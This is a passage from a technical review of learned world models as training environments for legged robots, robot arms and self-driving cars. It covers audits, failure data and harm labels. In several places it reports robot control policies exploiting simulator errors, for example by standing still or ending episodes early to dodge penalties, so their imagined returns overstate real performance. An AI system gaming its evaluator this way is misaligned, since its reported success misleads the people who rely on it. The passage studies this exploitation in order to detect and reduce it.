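The most detailed evidence on how policies exploit a learned world model comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an independent researcher's audit of the Robotic World Model. The audit examined the version for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its main network predicts 45 quantities, such as body speed and joint angles, 50 times a second. A second network predicts foot contacts and the end of the episode, which here means a fall, so it serves as a harm head.

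The model's developers released their code, one trained model and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh found no falls in the recording's 10,000 rows. The robot trots on flat ground throughout, following about twenty commands for speed and direction. The released code trains the main network on its own predictions over eight steps, but trains the fall predictor only on true states.

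Singh rebuilt the model, confirmed that its outputs and training gradients exactly matched those of the released code, and trained new simulators on the recording. Policies then learned to control the robot inside three of these simulators. To check how the policies would really behave, Singh ran them in a separate physics model of the robot, built by hand in MuJoCo. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model.

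The policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes. In imagination, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, about one, had ended in a fall. Choosing by imagined return would have favored these policies, whose returns were between 3.79 and 5.13, over a policy trained in the released model, which had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its physics episodes.

Two errors contributed to this. The policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. The fall predictor was also poor. When Singh gave the simulators the true history before real falls, they predicted a fall within 0.2 s in at most 12% of cases, even though the predicted states had little time to drift. The released model missed all eight such falls by its own policy. The network had nothing in the recording to learn harm from, much like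 driving models trained almost entirely on safe endings.

A low fall rate doesn't prove that the labels are good, either. Singh also trained policies in compressed copies of the released model. In the two most damaged copies, the policies stood still and ignored every command. They never fell, and these copies ranked third and fourth of nine on one measure of return in the physics model. Singh then introduced a walking score, on which standing still gets 0.07 and the developers' policy gets 0.94. A developer training against harm labels likewise needs a measure of usefulness, because a policy can avoid nearly all labelled harm by doing nothing.

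### Which safeguards helped in the audit

A follow-up to the Robotic World Model uses five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, to keep the policy away from states outside its model's training data. Singh found that this disagreement ranks errors well but underestimates their size. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate.

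The disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step, and by 31 after 100, to cover 68% of outcomes. So if the heads differ by 1 cm at the end of a two-second rollout, the margin should be around 31 cm. A developer can correct for a constant factor by changing the weight of the penalty, but no single weight can correct for a factor that grows during the rollout. The disagreement is too small partly because the five heads share 89% of their parameters and the released code feeds their average back to all of them at every step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

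The penalty alone did not prevent failure. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads on the same recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every physics episode. In another simulator, trained on 6 million steps from the physics model, the policy learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh traces part of this result to avoidable mistakes in that simulator's scaling and training length, but the result still shows that a policy can exploit the penalty meant as a safeguard, as well as the simulator's predictions.

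Better short-range accuracy did not lead to better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on physics data and tested 18 fine-tuned copies. All 18 predicted held-out walking more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them, including the three most accurate by either measure, produced policies that failed to walk. The accuracy tests follow recorded commands, so they do not measure accuracy in the states a policy visits while it is still learning.

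The best check was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator before training a new one. The developers' policy walks in the physics model, so it should also walk in a good learned simulator. The test measured how closely the trusted policy followed its commands and how much the heads disagreed while it walked. Across the released model and its 18 copies, these measures had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with how well newly trained policies walked. The number of imagined falls did not help rank the simulators, because falls were too rare in all of them. For the same reason, a developer cannot judge a harm head by counting the harms it flags while a competent policy is in control.

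This test was a secondary analysis, and the audit's primary comparisons of checks were inconclusive. All 19 simulators are derived from the one in which the trusted policy learned to walk, so the test may mainly measure how much each copy differs from the original. The test also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran nothing on hardware. The rebuilt simulators had about 0.1% of the data the developers report using, so their failure does not show that the original system fails. Even the policies trained in the released model were immature, and two later ones fell in 31% and 35% of episodes. The result about falls is still persuasive, because a network trained without examples of falls has no basis for predicting them on any robot.

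### Policies trained inside video world models

Video world models can predict success for actions that fail, an error that a policy can exploit. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the actions in successful robot demonstrations, replayed them in a simulator to see which now failed, and used a released world model to predict their value. The model gave a success-like value to 79% of 484 real failures in one group of tasks. In another group, it did so for only 2.5%, but it also predicted failure for almost every success. Its AUC was about 0.5 in both groups, so its predictions hardly depended on whether the actions worked. A low rate of false successes therefore doesn't show that a model can tell successes from failures.

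*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors mislead training. In one example, the world model shows a robot grasping an object, but the real robot, taking the same actions, misses it. The policy receives a reward for the imagined grasp, so training makes those actions more likely. The problem can get worse as training continues, because the improved policy takes actions that were rare in the world model's data. *WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up, adds that very random exploration makes the robot's movements less smooth and the world model's errors worse.

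*WoVR* takes two main precautions. It starts some rollouts close to the decisive moment, often just before the current policy fails, so the world model has fewer frames to get wrong. After a first round of training, it collects new rollouts from the improved policy and updates the world model with them. This update directly addresses the shift in p(x) because the new rollouts record real outcomes in the situations the policy now reaches.

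*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) instead freezes the models that generate the feedback, so the policy can't change them to its own advantage, but it can still find actions that the models already get wrong.

### How much the reward reader matters

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven video world models as training environments. They started with a policy trained by imitation, trained it further inside each world model, and tested it in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. They did this with each of three sources of reward: a small network trained on simulator recordings, a general vision-language model, and a measure of similarity to an image of the completed task. The table gives success rates for five of the models on a task in which the robot presses a bell.

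| World model | Trained reward network | Vision-language model | Similarity to goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.4% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 48.4% | 52.2% |

The policy's success rate was 43.8% before this training. A policy trained in the physics simulator with the simulator's own reward reached 87.3%. Every combination of world model and reward improved on the starting policy, on this task and on a second one, and the world models ranked similarly under all three rewards. Using the vision-language model as the reader instead of the trained network lowered success by about 13 points each for RoboScape and Cosmos-Predict, but by less than 3 for Ctrl-World. The vision-language model may have misread some generators' videos more often than others',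 but each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain part of the gap.

Jin and colleagues could not use the simulator's own success test in the learned environments, because the test reads positions that a generated video does not contain. They note that policies may still have exploited the learned rewards during training. They report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its success in the physics simulator, so if a policy improved at first and later began to exploit errors, the table would show its peak and not the later decline. A developer with only the video model cannot choose the stopping point this way.

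### Where training in imagination improved real robots

Several teams have nevertheless improved real robots by training policies inside video models:

| Training method | Robot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% success | 80.0% success |
| Jiang and colleagues | Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% success | 28.9% success |
| Jin and colleagues | Two-armed ALOHA robot, lifting a bottle | 10% progress | 25% and 30% progress |

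The first two rows are based on 90 trials per policy and the last on only 10. An earlier method, which treats the world model as an ordinary simulator, reached 64.5% on the Franka arm and 18.9% on the Piper, so the precautions in *WoVR* seem to account for much of the gain.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, report gains of 24–30% on a real robot arm, using a vision-language model to judge attempts generated by the world model. For their simulated tasks, they built a reward model that avoids some inherited errors. They ran the same actions in a physics simulator and in the world model, then trained the reward model to predict the outcome in the simulator from the generated video. They say the rewards are still noisy.

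These successes don't contradict Singh's failures. The video studies began with policies that already succeeded on some attempts, and *WoVR* kept many rollouts short and updated its world model. In the walking simulators that failed, the policies had moved far from the recorded data.

Another method reduces the reward when the video looks unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to estimate a hallucination score H by comparing generated videos with recordings of the same actions. The policy then receives

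adjusted reward = (1 − αH) · reward,

where α sets the strength of the reduction. On a real G1 robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 trials. The best value of α differed between groups of simulated tasks, from 0.3 to 1, so a developer would need real or simulated outcomes to set it.

This formula would not work for a harm cost. When the world model leaves out a collision, the cost is 0, and multiplying it by anything still gives 0. The developer would have to add a penalty for unreliable video, such as αH, to the cost instead. If that penalty were too high, the policy might learn to end its episodes immediately, as happened in Singh's audit when the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking.

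All the gains on real robots were measured in completed tasks or progress. They do not show whether the policies also became safer, and in the drawer experiment a serious kind of failure became more common as the success rate rose. A modest number of trials cannot show whether rare harms became less frequent. A policy that caused no damage in 90 trials could have a true damage rate of about 3%.

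## Adding failures to the world model's training data

A world model that has rarely seen a crash or a dropped cup will rarely depict one, so the most direct remedy is to add failures to its training data. Developers have four main sources:

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real accident footage | Shows real outcomes | Scarce, and nobody can replay a crash with a different action |
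| Failures staged in a physics simulator | Cheap, safe and exactly labelled | Follow the simulator's rules |
| Failed attempts by partly trained policies | Match the mistakes that policies make | Become rarer as the policy improves |
| Near-successes | Show the small differences that decide the outcome | Someone has to produce them for each task |

Training on accident footage helped the Wisconsin team's neutral model show most of the real collisions that Vista left out. With the other three sources, a developer can choose which mistakes to record.

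### ReSim's staged driving hazards

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) mixes dangerous driving staged in the CARLA simulator with recordings from real roads. The training set has 4 million clips of ordinary driving from online videos, 85,000 clips of expert driving with recorded paths, and 88,000 clips from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips, or roughly 1% of all clips, are hazardous.

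In each hazardous clip, a competent driving program controls the car for one second. For the next four seconds, another program turns the wheel slightly or sharply, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and accelerates into the car ahead.

ReSim, a video model built on CogVideoX, generates four seconds of video from nine past frames and a planned path. During training, Yang and colleagues hid the path for half of the real expert clips so the model could also learn to predict without one. They never hid it for CARLA clips, where the earlier frames don't show that the car is about to swerve. Unexplained swerves could interfere with what the model learns about normal driving.

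They also added a loss on motion. If x(i) is the compressed code of recorded frame i and d(i) is the model's prediction of it, the loss is

Σ (1/s) · ‖(d(i+j) − d(i)) − (x(i+j) − x(i))‖²,

summed over all frames i and over gaps j from 1 to 4. The factor s adjusts for the typical amount of motion over each gap. This penalises the model if an object moves by the wrong amount between two frames, even when each frame looks good.

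Yang and colleagues measured how well ReSim follows a path by using a network to estimate the car's path from video. On 540 clips from a Waymo dataset that was not in ReSim's training data, the average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim trained without CARLA and 0.86 for the full model. The same network had an error of 0.58 on the real videos, so much of the full model's error may come from the measurement. Fifteen people also compared the three models' videos of hazardous paths, and they most often chose the full ReSim for both realism and path following.

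Neither test counts collisions, so neither shows how often ReSim omits a real crash or adds a false one. Yang and colleagues also show a generated car wrongly crossing a parapet, an error that could hide a crash.

### ReSim's reward model

A second network, Video2Reward, scores the generated video. DINOv2, a general image network that stays frozen, processes each frame, and a small trained head combines the results into one number. Yang and colleagues trained the head only on CARLA, using 35,000 clips and the simulator's infraction score, which penalises collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. Video2Reward is therefore broader than a harm label, since a low score could mean that the car hit someone or that it held up traffic.

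In one test, the reward model had to score an expert path above one taken at random from another scene. It did better than the alternatives on both CARLA and real scenes. But Yang and colleagues only assumed that the random paths were unsafe, and a path that veers off the road is easier to reject than one that passes slightly too close to a cyclist.

The second, more informative test used 300 real scenes from NAVSIM in which one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's path, Video2Reward scored each video, and the system chose the path with the higher score.

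| How the path was chosen | Average NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Vista's video and Vista's own reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two policies | 66.8 |
| ReSim trained without CARLA, with Video2Reward | 69.7 |
| Full ReSim, with Video2Reward | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

If the gap between the two paths was similar in every scene, the full system chose the better path about 78% of the time, compared with 74% when the world model was trained without CARLA clips. The simulated clips thus changed the result in about 14 of the 300 scenes. This gain is useful, but most of the improvement over Vista came from other parts of the system. The test also shows that a reward model trained on CARLA's graphics can rank generated videos of real streets, though it chose wrongly in more than a fifth of the scenes.

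### Simulated failures in robot handling

Robot recordings have a similar bias, because most show someone completing a task. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five existing world models on simulated grasps, about half of which failed. They measured how far the predicted points on each object were from their true positions in the image. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models often left an object standing where the real gripper would have knocked it over.

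Zhao and colleagues built a dataset of 62,125 simulated attempts to grasp 96 objects. They started from successful grasps and changed the gripper's position, its angle or the moment it closed. In 13,577 of these attempts, something went wrong, such as an object slipping or tipping. The simulator recorded the object's exact motion and every contact.

They used this record for two extra training losses. One measures the prediction error only around the object and the gripper, because they take up too little of the picture to affect training much otherwise. The other requires the model's internal features to follow the same points on the object's surface from frame to frame.

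For Cosmos 3 Nano, a version of NVIDIA's model, the new data reduced the object error from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels, and adding the extra losses reduced it to 6.51. For another model, DreamDojo, the error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, so the method does not work with every generator.

The first comparison does not isolate the effect of failures, because the new data also includes successful grasps and familiarises the model with the simulator. Zhao and colleagues also varied the mixture of data in smaller training runs of equal size. Training on successful holding alone gave an error of 7.70 pixels. Replacing half of those examples with failed contacts reduced the error to between 7.06 and 7.31 pixels, depending on the type of contact. This is a reduction of 5–8%, compared with 28% in the first comparison.

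The test most relevant to harm labels used 100 pairs of attempts that began with the same image but involved different actions. Before the new training, Cosmos 3 Nano predicted the difference between the two results less accurately than a baseline in which nothing moves. The training reduced its error by 43%, to well below the baseline's.

The real-world evidence is limited to video. On recordings of real failed grasps, the trained model's frames were slightly closer to the true ones, by 0.68 dB, or about 14% less squared pixel error. Zhao and colleagues did not measure object motion in these videos or run a policy on a robot.

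### Failures that almost succeed

A video of a gripper closing a centimetre beside a cup looks much like one of a successful grasp. In World-VLA-Loop, Liu and colleagues found that existing video models often showed success in such cases. They collected near-successes by slightly changing successful movements, recording a policy's own failures and having people steer a real arm.

Leaving the near-successes out of the training data lowered the share of generated videos with the correct outcome from 92% to 60% on one simulated task, from 90% to 66% on another, and from 90% to 54% on recordings from the real robot. These are the largest effects of failure data in any of the robot studies. Part of the drop is unsurprising, since a model that always shows success would be right only on the successful test cases, and would score 50% if those were half of the total.

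Collecting near-successes once was not enough. After the first round of policy training, the robot moved in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model did not predict what this movement would do. A second round with a retrained world model corrected this.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, combined two sources of failure. They moved objects, added noise to the controls and scripted errors in a simulator, which produced obvious mistakes. They also ran policies saved partway through training, which often failed late and in ways that looked almost like success. Their world model predicts latent states rather than video. After learning from both successes and failures, it trains on matched pairs:

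1. A vision-language model marks the moment when each failed attempt goes wrong.
2. The program pairs a successful segment with the most similar failure from the same task, at about the same point in the attempt.
3. A loss of max(0, 0.7 − D) pushes their predicted latent states apart until the distance D between them reaches 0.7.

The frozen world model then helps to train a policy by rewarding actions whose predicted result is close to a successful one. The table shows the policy's success rate on RoboTwin, first in tidy scenes and then in scenes with random clutter and lighting:

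| World model used in training | Tidy scenes | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Failures added | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Failures and matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Failures and randomly matched pairs | 78.3% | 77.1% |

Adding failures contributed 0.6 and 1.6 points, and matching them carefully contributed about 2.7 more. With random matching, the policy did worse than with no world model. Two random attempts differ in layout and progress, so the model can separate them without learning what caused the failure. The same could happen to a harm reporter if all its dangerous examples come from one simulator and all its safe ones from real cameras.

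The three robot studies differ in what they tested on hardware:

| Study | Test on real hardware | Comparison without failure data |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldGuide* | Policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two other policies | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Similarity of generated and recorded video only | No |
| World-VLA-Loop | Correct outcomes in generated video rose from 54% to 90% | Yes |
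| World-VLA-Loop | Policy successes in 30 trials rose from 4 to 15 and from 8 to 16 on two tasks | No |

Only the third row isolates the effect of failure data on the real robot, and it measures the world model rather than the policy. The difference of four successes in the first row could easily be chance.

### A model tuned on successes that still showed failures

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their robot world model, Prophet, only on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings. Prophet still generated failures in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it, which seems to suggest that failure data is unnecessary.

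However, Prophet had already learned from much more than BRIDGE. Zhang and colleagues started with Cosmos-Predict 2 and pretrained it on more than 31 million sequences sampled from several robot datasets, including recordings of robots at "play" with objects. If even a small share of these sequences showed failed attempts, Prophet did not learn about failure only from successes.

Pretraining reduced the error in generated motion by about 15% on recordings from their own robot, but they did not test its effect on failures. In a policy-training test with only 400 BRIDGE samples for fine-tuning, Cosmos-Predict 2 raised a policy's success on four simulated tasks from 23.3% to 32.3%, and Prophet raised it to 36.5%. Cosmos-Predict 2 therefore achieved about two thirds of Prophet's gain without Prophet's extra pretraining or longer memory of past frames.

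Zhang and colleagues' evidence that Prophet can simulate failures is a set of example images. They did not count how often Prophet showed a failure when the same actions would really fail, or how often it showed one when they would really succeed. The realistic examples show that Prophet can depict failure, but not that it predicts failure when it would really occur.

Some failures are also easier to generate than others. A model can show an arm stopping short just by drawing the commanded movement, but it has to predict the effects of contact to show a cup slipping from a poor grip. This may explain why Prophet could produce failures even though Liu and colleagues found that Cosmos-Predict 2, the model Prophet started from, often turned near misses into successes. Prophet also generated missed grasps in LIBERO, but it had been adapted to those tasks using data that included a policy's own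 attempts, some of which had presumably failed.

### What added failures cannot fix

A world model trained on simulated failures can learn the simulator's errors, such as tyres that grip too well, along with its physics. ReSim's hazardous clips and reward model both come from CARLA, so if CARLA simulates a type of impact wrongly, the video and the score may both be wrong in the same way. Some failures are also hard to simulate. Zhang and colleagues trained a robot to pull a tissue from a box, a task they consider impossible to simulate accurately in standard physics simulators.

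Rare harms remain rare in the training data unless someone thinks to stage them. The hazards in ReSim come from the car's own bad driving, so the model learns little from them about a child running into the road. The robot datasets from the three studies contain missed, pushed and dropped objects, but no staged injuries to people. Collecting failures from a policy's own mistakes also takes more attempts as the policy improves. Collecting 50 failures takes about 100 attempts if the policy fails half the time, but 5,000 if it fails 1% of the time.

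Adding too many failures can cause false alarms. Suppose that a certain kind of traffic situation ends in a collision with probability p, and nothing in the frames or the planned path reveals when. If crashes are k times as common relative to safe endings in the training data as on real roads, a model that fits the data will show a collision with probability

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and k = 50, this is 34%, so a crash that happens in one of every hundred real cases would appear in about a third of the rollouts. A developer who knows k can correct the estimated probability, but not the label of a single rollout. For staged failures, k is usually unknown because nobody knows how often the same event happens in reality.

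The neutral driving model, trained on many crash clips, showed more false collisions than Vista on the ordinary clips from the accident collection. The robot studies do not report false alarms separately. The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues, who replaced half of the successful examples with a mixture of failed contacts and found that the error in predicting a securely held object rose by 7%. Either the added failures or the loss of half the successes could have caused the increase, since the total amount of data stayed the same.

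Yang and colleagues supplied the planned path with every hazardous clip. This should limit false alarms when the car's own action causes the crash. It helps less when another road user causes the crash, because the same planned path can then end safely or in a collision.

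## Keeping an explicit state beside the generator

The methods so far all start with a generator that stores no positions or contacts, then try to recover them. A developer can instead keep the scene in an explicit form and use the generator only to draw it. In some systems, a physics or traffic simulator moves everything. Others reconstruct a real street in three dimensions and edit it, or use a network to predict a map or grid of the scene. The harm label can accurately describe different things, depending on what moves the objects.

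### A simulator moves the objects and a generator draws them

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) places a generator between a driving simulator and the software under test. The simulator renders a frame, the generator redraws it with different weather or surroundings, and the driving software responds to the new picture. The simulator then carries out the steering commands in its own unchanged world. In 108 simulations, this exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's built-in conditions did. The simulator tracked the car's position, so nobody had to find the failures in the generated images.

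NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer gives the generator more detailed guidance. According to *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), it can take four versions of a simulator's video: a blurred copy, the edges, a depth map, and a segmentation map that gives each object its own colour. Each input has a control branch, a small network attached to a frozen video generator. The branches add

Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

to the generator's activations, where hᵢ is the output of branch i and wᵢ is its weight at a particular place in the picture and moment in the video. For example, a developer can give the edges full weight on a robot and the segmentation map full weight on the background. The robot then roughly keeps its outline while the look of the kitchen around it changes. A harm label would come from the original simulation and be true of that simulation, whatever the generator draws.

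A newer NVIDIA model, OmniDreams, draws the images while a policy is driving. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe the following cycle:

1. The policy plans a path from the latest images.
2. AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator, moves the car along this path and updates the other road users.
3. A program draws the stored scene from the car's viewpoint, using lines for the lanes and shaded boxes for the road users.
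4. OmniDreams turns this drawing, a text prompt and its recent frames into realistic video, which goes to the policy.

The label comes from AlpaSim's record of collisions and is accurate for the stored boxes and paths. Waymo's layout control could supply labels similarly if a program also tracked contacts between objects in the layout.

The other road users' paths often come from recordings, and a recorded car cannot react. If the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it. Basant and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving policy, in AlpaSim and found a collision rate of 6.9%, including 5.3 percentage points from rear collisions. They do not say how many of these a real driver would have avoided. A harm reporter trained on such labels could learn that braking is dangerous. A developer can use a traffic model to make the other cars react, but the labels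 then depend on how well that model predicts human drivers.

### Reconstructed streets with collision scores

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) builds crash tests from recordings of ordinary driving. It trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on about 20 seconds of each recording. A NeRF is a network that represents a scene in three dimensions, so a program can render the scene from positions the camera never occupied. Each vehicle has its own box, which a developer can move. The tests place a vehicle so that the car under test will hit it in about four seconds unless the car brakes or steers.

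A simple vehicle model stores the car's position, heading and speed, and updates them from the policy's commands. The NeRF only draws the result. The score for each run is

- 5 if there is no collision;
- 4 · max(0, 1 − v/v₀) if there is one,

where v is the relative speed at impact and v₀ is what it would have been if the car had done nothing. In the example of the car approaching a cyclist at 10 m/s, doing nothing scores 0, braking at 8 m/s² scores 3.2, and braking at 9 m/s² scores 5. Even the lightest touch costs a full point.

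Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. The table shows some of the results for UniAD, a driving network, and for a simple rule that brakes when UniAD detects something ahead:

| Driving system | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Score | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's planned path | 87.8% | 0.84 | 98.4% | 0.10 |
| UniAD with a separate collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 3.54 | 92.4% | 0.66 |
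| Braking rule | 9.6% | 4.72 | 100% | 1.80 |

The braking rule hits every oncoming vehicle, yet it has the best score in that test because it hits them at lower speed. It would rank last under a yes-or-no harm label. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) later reported a score of 2.38 against oncoming vehicles on the same test.

These labels are accurate for an edited street with simplified physics. The vehicle model leaves out friction, suspension and delays, and the other vehicle follows a fixed path. There are no pedestrians, because the renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape.

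Many newer simulators use Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many soft, coloured blobs and renders it faster. The blobs do not form solid surfaces, and according to *CARLA-GS* (2026), the basic method does not guarantee stable geometry or physically consistent interactions. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background, which gives a physics engine distinct objects to act on. Simulators for robot arms and walking robots already combine splatting with physics engines, but *REAP* (2026) reports that an equally realistic combination for cars is still missing.

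AlpaSim's usual renderer, NuRec, is also based on splatting, and its images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. The AlpaSim protocol counts a collision only if the car is within 4 m of that route. Basant and colleagues found that, under this protocol, four policies ranked in the same order with NuRec's images as with OmniDreams's. But if a car swerves 5 m off the route and hits a wall, the collision isn't counted. Anyone reusing these results as harm labels should treat such a drive as unlabelled rather than safe.

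### Predicted grids and maps

*GenieDrive* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the space around the car into a grid of small cells and records what occupies each one, such as a vehicle or the road surface. A network predicts the next grid from earlier grids and the driving command, so the developer does not have to supply the future paths of other road users. A program projects the predicted grid into each camera's view, and a video model turns these projections into realistic images.

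A program can compute a harm label from the grid by checking whether the car's outline overlaps an occupied cell. The label describes the network's prediction, so an error in that prediction can make the label wrong.

Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by dividing the number of cells occupied in both the predicted and true grids by the number occupied in either. Accuracy was 57% one second ahead, 47% at three seconds and 36% at six. They don't report a rate of missed collisions, and it can't be calculated from these figures because much of a grid is buildings and road. The grids also come only twice a second. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 5 m between them, so a program has to check the whole path between two grids for contact.

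*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and KAIST, looks similar but does not predict the map first. It uses two video networks, one for the camera view and one for a schematic view from above. They exchange information throughout generation, so neither video is simply a rendering of the other. For training, a program drew the overhead videos from annotated recordings. In use, the model needs only one camera image, with no map or vehicle positions.

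The overhead view covers a square 69.3 m across with 480 pixels per side, so each pixel represents about 14 cm. Vehicles appear as simple shapes with red fronts and blue rears, and pedestrians are yellow. A program could find these shapes by colour and measure the gaps between them much more easily than in camera video. A gap of 0.44 m would be about three pixels wide, which a program could measure if the generated edges are sharp enough.

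A label read from this map is true only of the outcome shown in that rollout. The generated car may also not follow its command. On 200 test clips, its path was 3.8 m from the true one on average, compared with 5.9 m for a version of OmniDreams that generates only the camera view. In one example, the same starting image and path led to a collision with one random seed but not with another, so a single rollout can miss a possible harm.

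The overhead training seems to make traffic more believable. Both models received the road layout, and in 375 comparisons people preferred BirdDreams 57% of the time and the camera-only model 24% of the time. They reported impossible motion, such as vehicles vanishing or passing through objects, in 9% of BirdDreams videos and 27% of the camera-only model's. They listed faults only in the video they had rejected, so the true rates may be higher.

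BirdDreams can also generate an overhead video to match an existing camera video, which would make it another tool for reading rollouts from other models. Seo and colleagues show an example but don't measure how accurately the overhead video places the vehicles.

### When the picture departs from the stored state

Keeping a separate state introduces a new kind of error, because the generator may draw something that doesn't match the state. The label comes from the state, but the harm reporter and the policy receive the picture. In *Cosmos-Transfer1*, a generated workshop has a tool rack that was not in the original. With only a depth map as input, the model left out a solid line in the middle of a road, and with only a segmentation map it drew cars facing in implausible directions. Combining the two inputs improved both scenes.

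Such changes can teach a harm reporter the wrong lesson even when every label is correct for the simulated world:

| What the generator does | Label from the stored state | What a harm reporter could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a cyclist whom the car hits | Harm | An empty road is dangerous |
| Adds a pedestrian in the car's path | No harm | Driving into people is harmless |
| Draws a cyclist 1 m too far away | Harm | A car can hit a cyclist from a metre away |
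| Covers a dry road with snow | No harm, because the car stops in time | Cars stop as quickly on snow as on a dry road |

The last case can arise in the method of Baresi and colleagues, who say they do not model changes in friction. A real car might not stop in time, as on the wet road in the earlier example.

People added by the generator are especially damaging because simulated collisions with people are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 rollouts contain a simulated collision with a pedestrian, and the generator adds a pedestrian to the car's path in 0.5% of the rest. About 50 more videos will show the car driving into someone, all labelled harmless. A reporter that cannot tell the two groups apart will learn that driving into a pedestrian causes harm only half the time.

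A policy training inside the simulator has no reason to brake for a cyclist missing from its observations, but the simulator still penalises it for the collision. The policy may become too cautious on empty roads.

### Testing agreement between the picture and the state

The usual test is to extract the same information from the generated video and compare it with the input. Basant and colleagues ran an object detector on OmniDreams's frames. The score for vehicles was 0.400, where 1 is perfect. This measure tolerates errors in distance from the camera, and a version that penalises them gave 0.255. Basant and colleagues don't report a score for the original recordings, so the detector may have caused some of the errors.

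Contact is hard to test with these measures because they allow errors much larger than the gap between touching and missing. Ljungbergh and colleagues count a vehicle as correctly detected if its estimated centre is within 2 m of the true one. This shows that the policy could have noticed the vehicle, but not that the picture and the state agree about whether something was touched. In the robot tests in *Cosmos-Transfer1*, the overlap between the simulated and generated outlines of the robot, divided by their combined area, was at most 0.63. A gripper finger 2 cm wide would get this score if it were drawn about 4.5 mm to one side. A few millimetres can decide whether a gripper touches a cup, though some of the difference between the outlines may come from the program that finds them.

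Thin structures such as cables and railings cover few pixels, and segmentation maps often show broad regions without fine detail. In the robot tests, the best edge-matching score was 0.40 out of 1, under a strict measure that requires edges to align to the pixel. The generator also works on compressed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so a pole four pixels wide fills only a quarter of a block's width.

When one object occludes another, the picture and the state can correctly differ. A child standing behind a van should be in the state but not in the camera image. The test therefore has to calculate which objects should be visible. This is difficult when only a foot or the edge of a wheel shows, and in reconstructed scenes the original camera may never have recorded what is behind the van.

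An average score can also hide missing objects. The segmentation score in *Cosmos-Transfer1* leaves out any pair of outlines that overlap by less than 10%, so an object that the generator removes may not lower the score. For harm labels, a developer should count stored objects that are missing from the picture and drawn objects that are missing from the state, and report these counts separately for the area near the car or robot.

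Baresi and colleagues check only the road. A program compares the road's shape before and after redrawing and rejects the image if the shape has changed too much. They report a false-positive rate as low as 3%, where a false positive is an invalid image that passes. To prevent changes to the road's shape, they also tried keeping the simulator's own pixels for the road and redrawing only the surroundings, which produced the most valid images of their three redrawing methods. A developer could also keep the simulator's pixels around a possible contact, though that part of the picture would still look simulated.

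### Harms outside the specification

Someone has to decide what the state contains and write the rules that turn it into harm labels. *Cosmos-Transfer1* shows one street in fog, in evening light, in heavy snow and with houses burning on both sides. The text prompt adds the fire, while the map, boxes and lidar input stay the same. A simulator whose state contained only those three inputs would give the same label for driving past the burning houses as for driving through the fog.

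Basant and colleagues had a similar problem when they inserted uncommon objects, such as unusual animals, into OmniDreams's first frame. The object had no box in the stored scene, and the conflicting inputs often produced visual faults. They then trained a version with some of the moving boxes randomly removed, so it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. This improves the video but leaves the label unchanged, because the car can still drive through the animal on screen without AlpaSim recording a collision. The training may also make the generator more likely to draw road users that the state does not contain.

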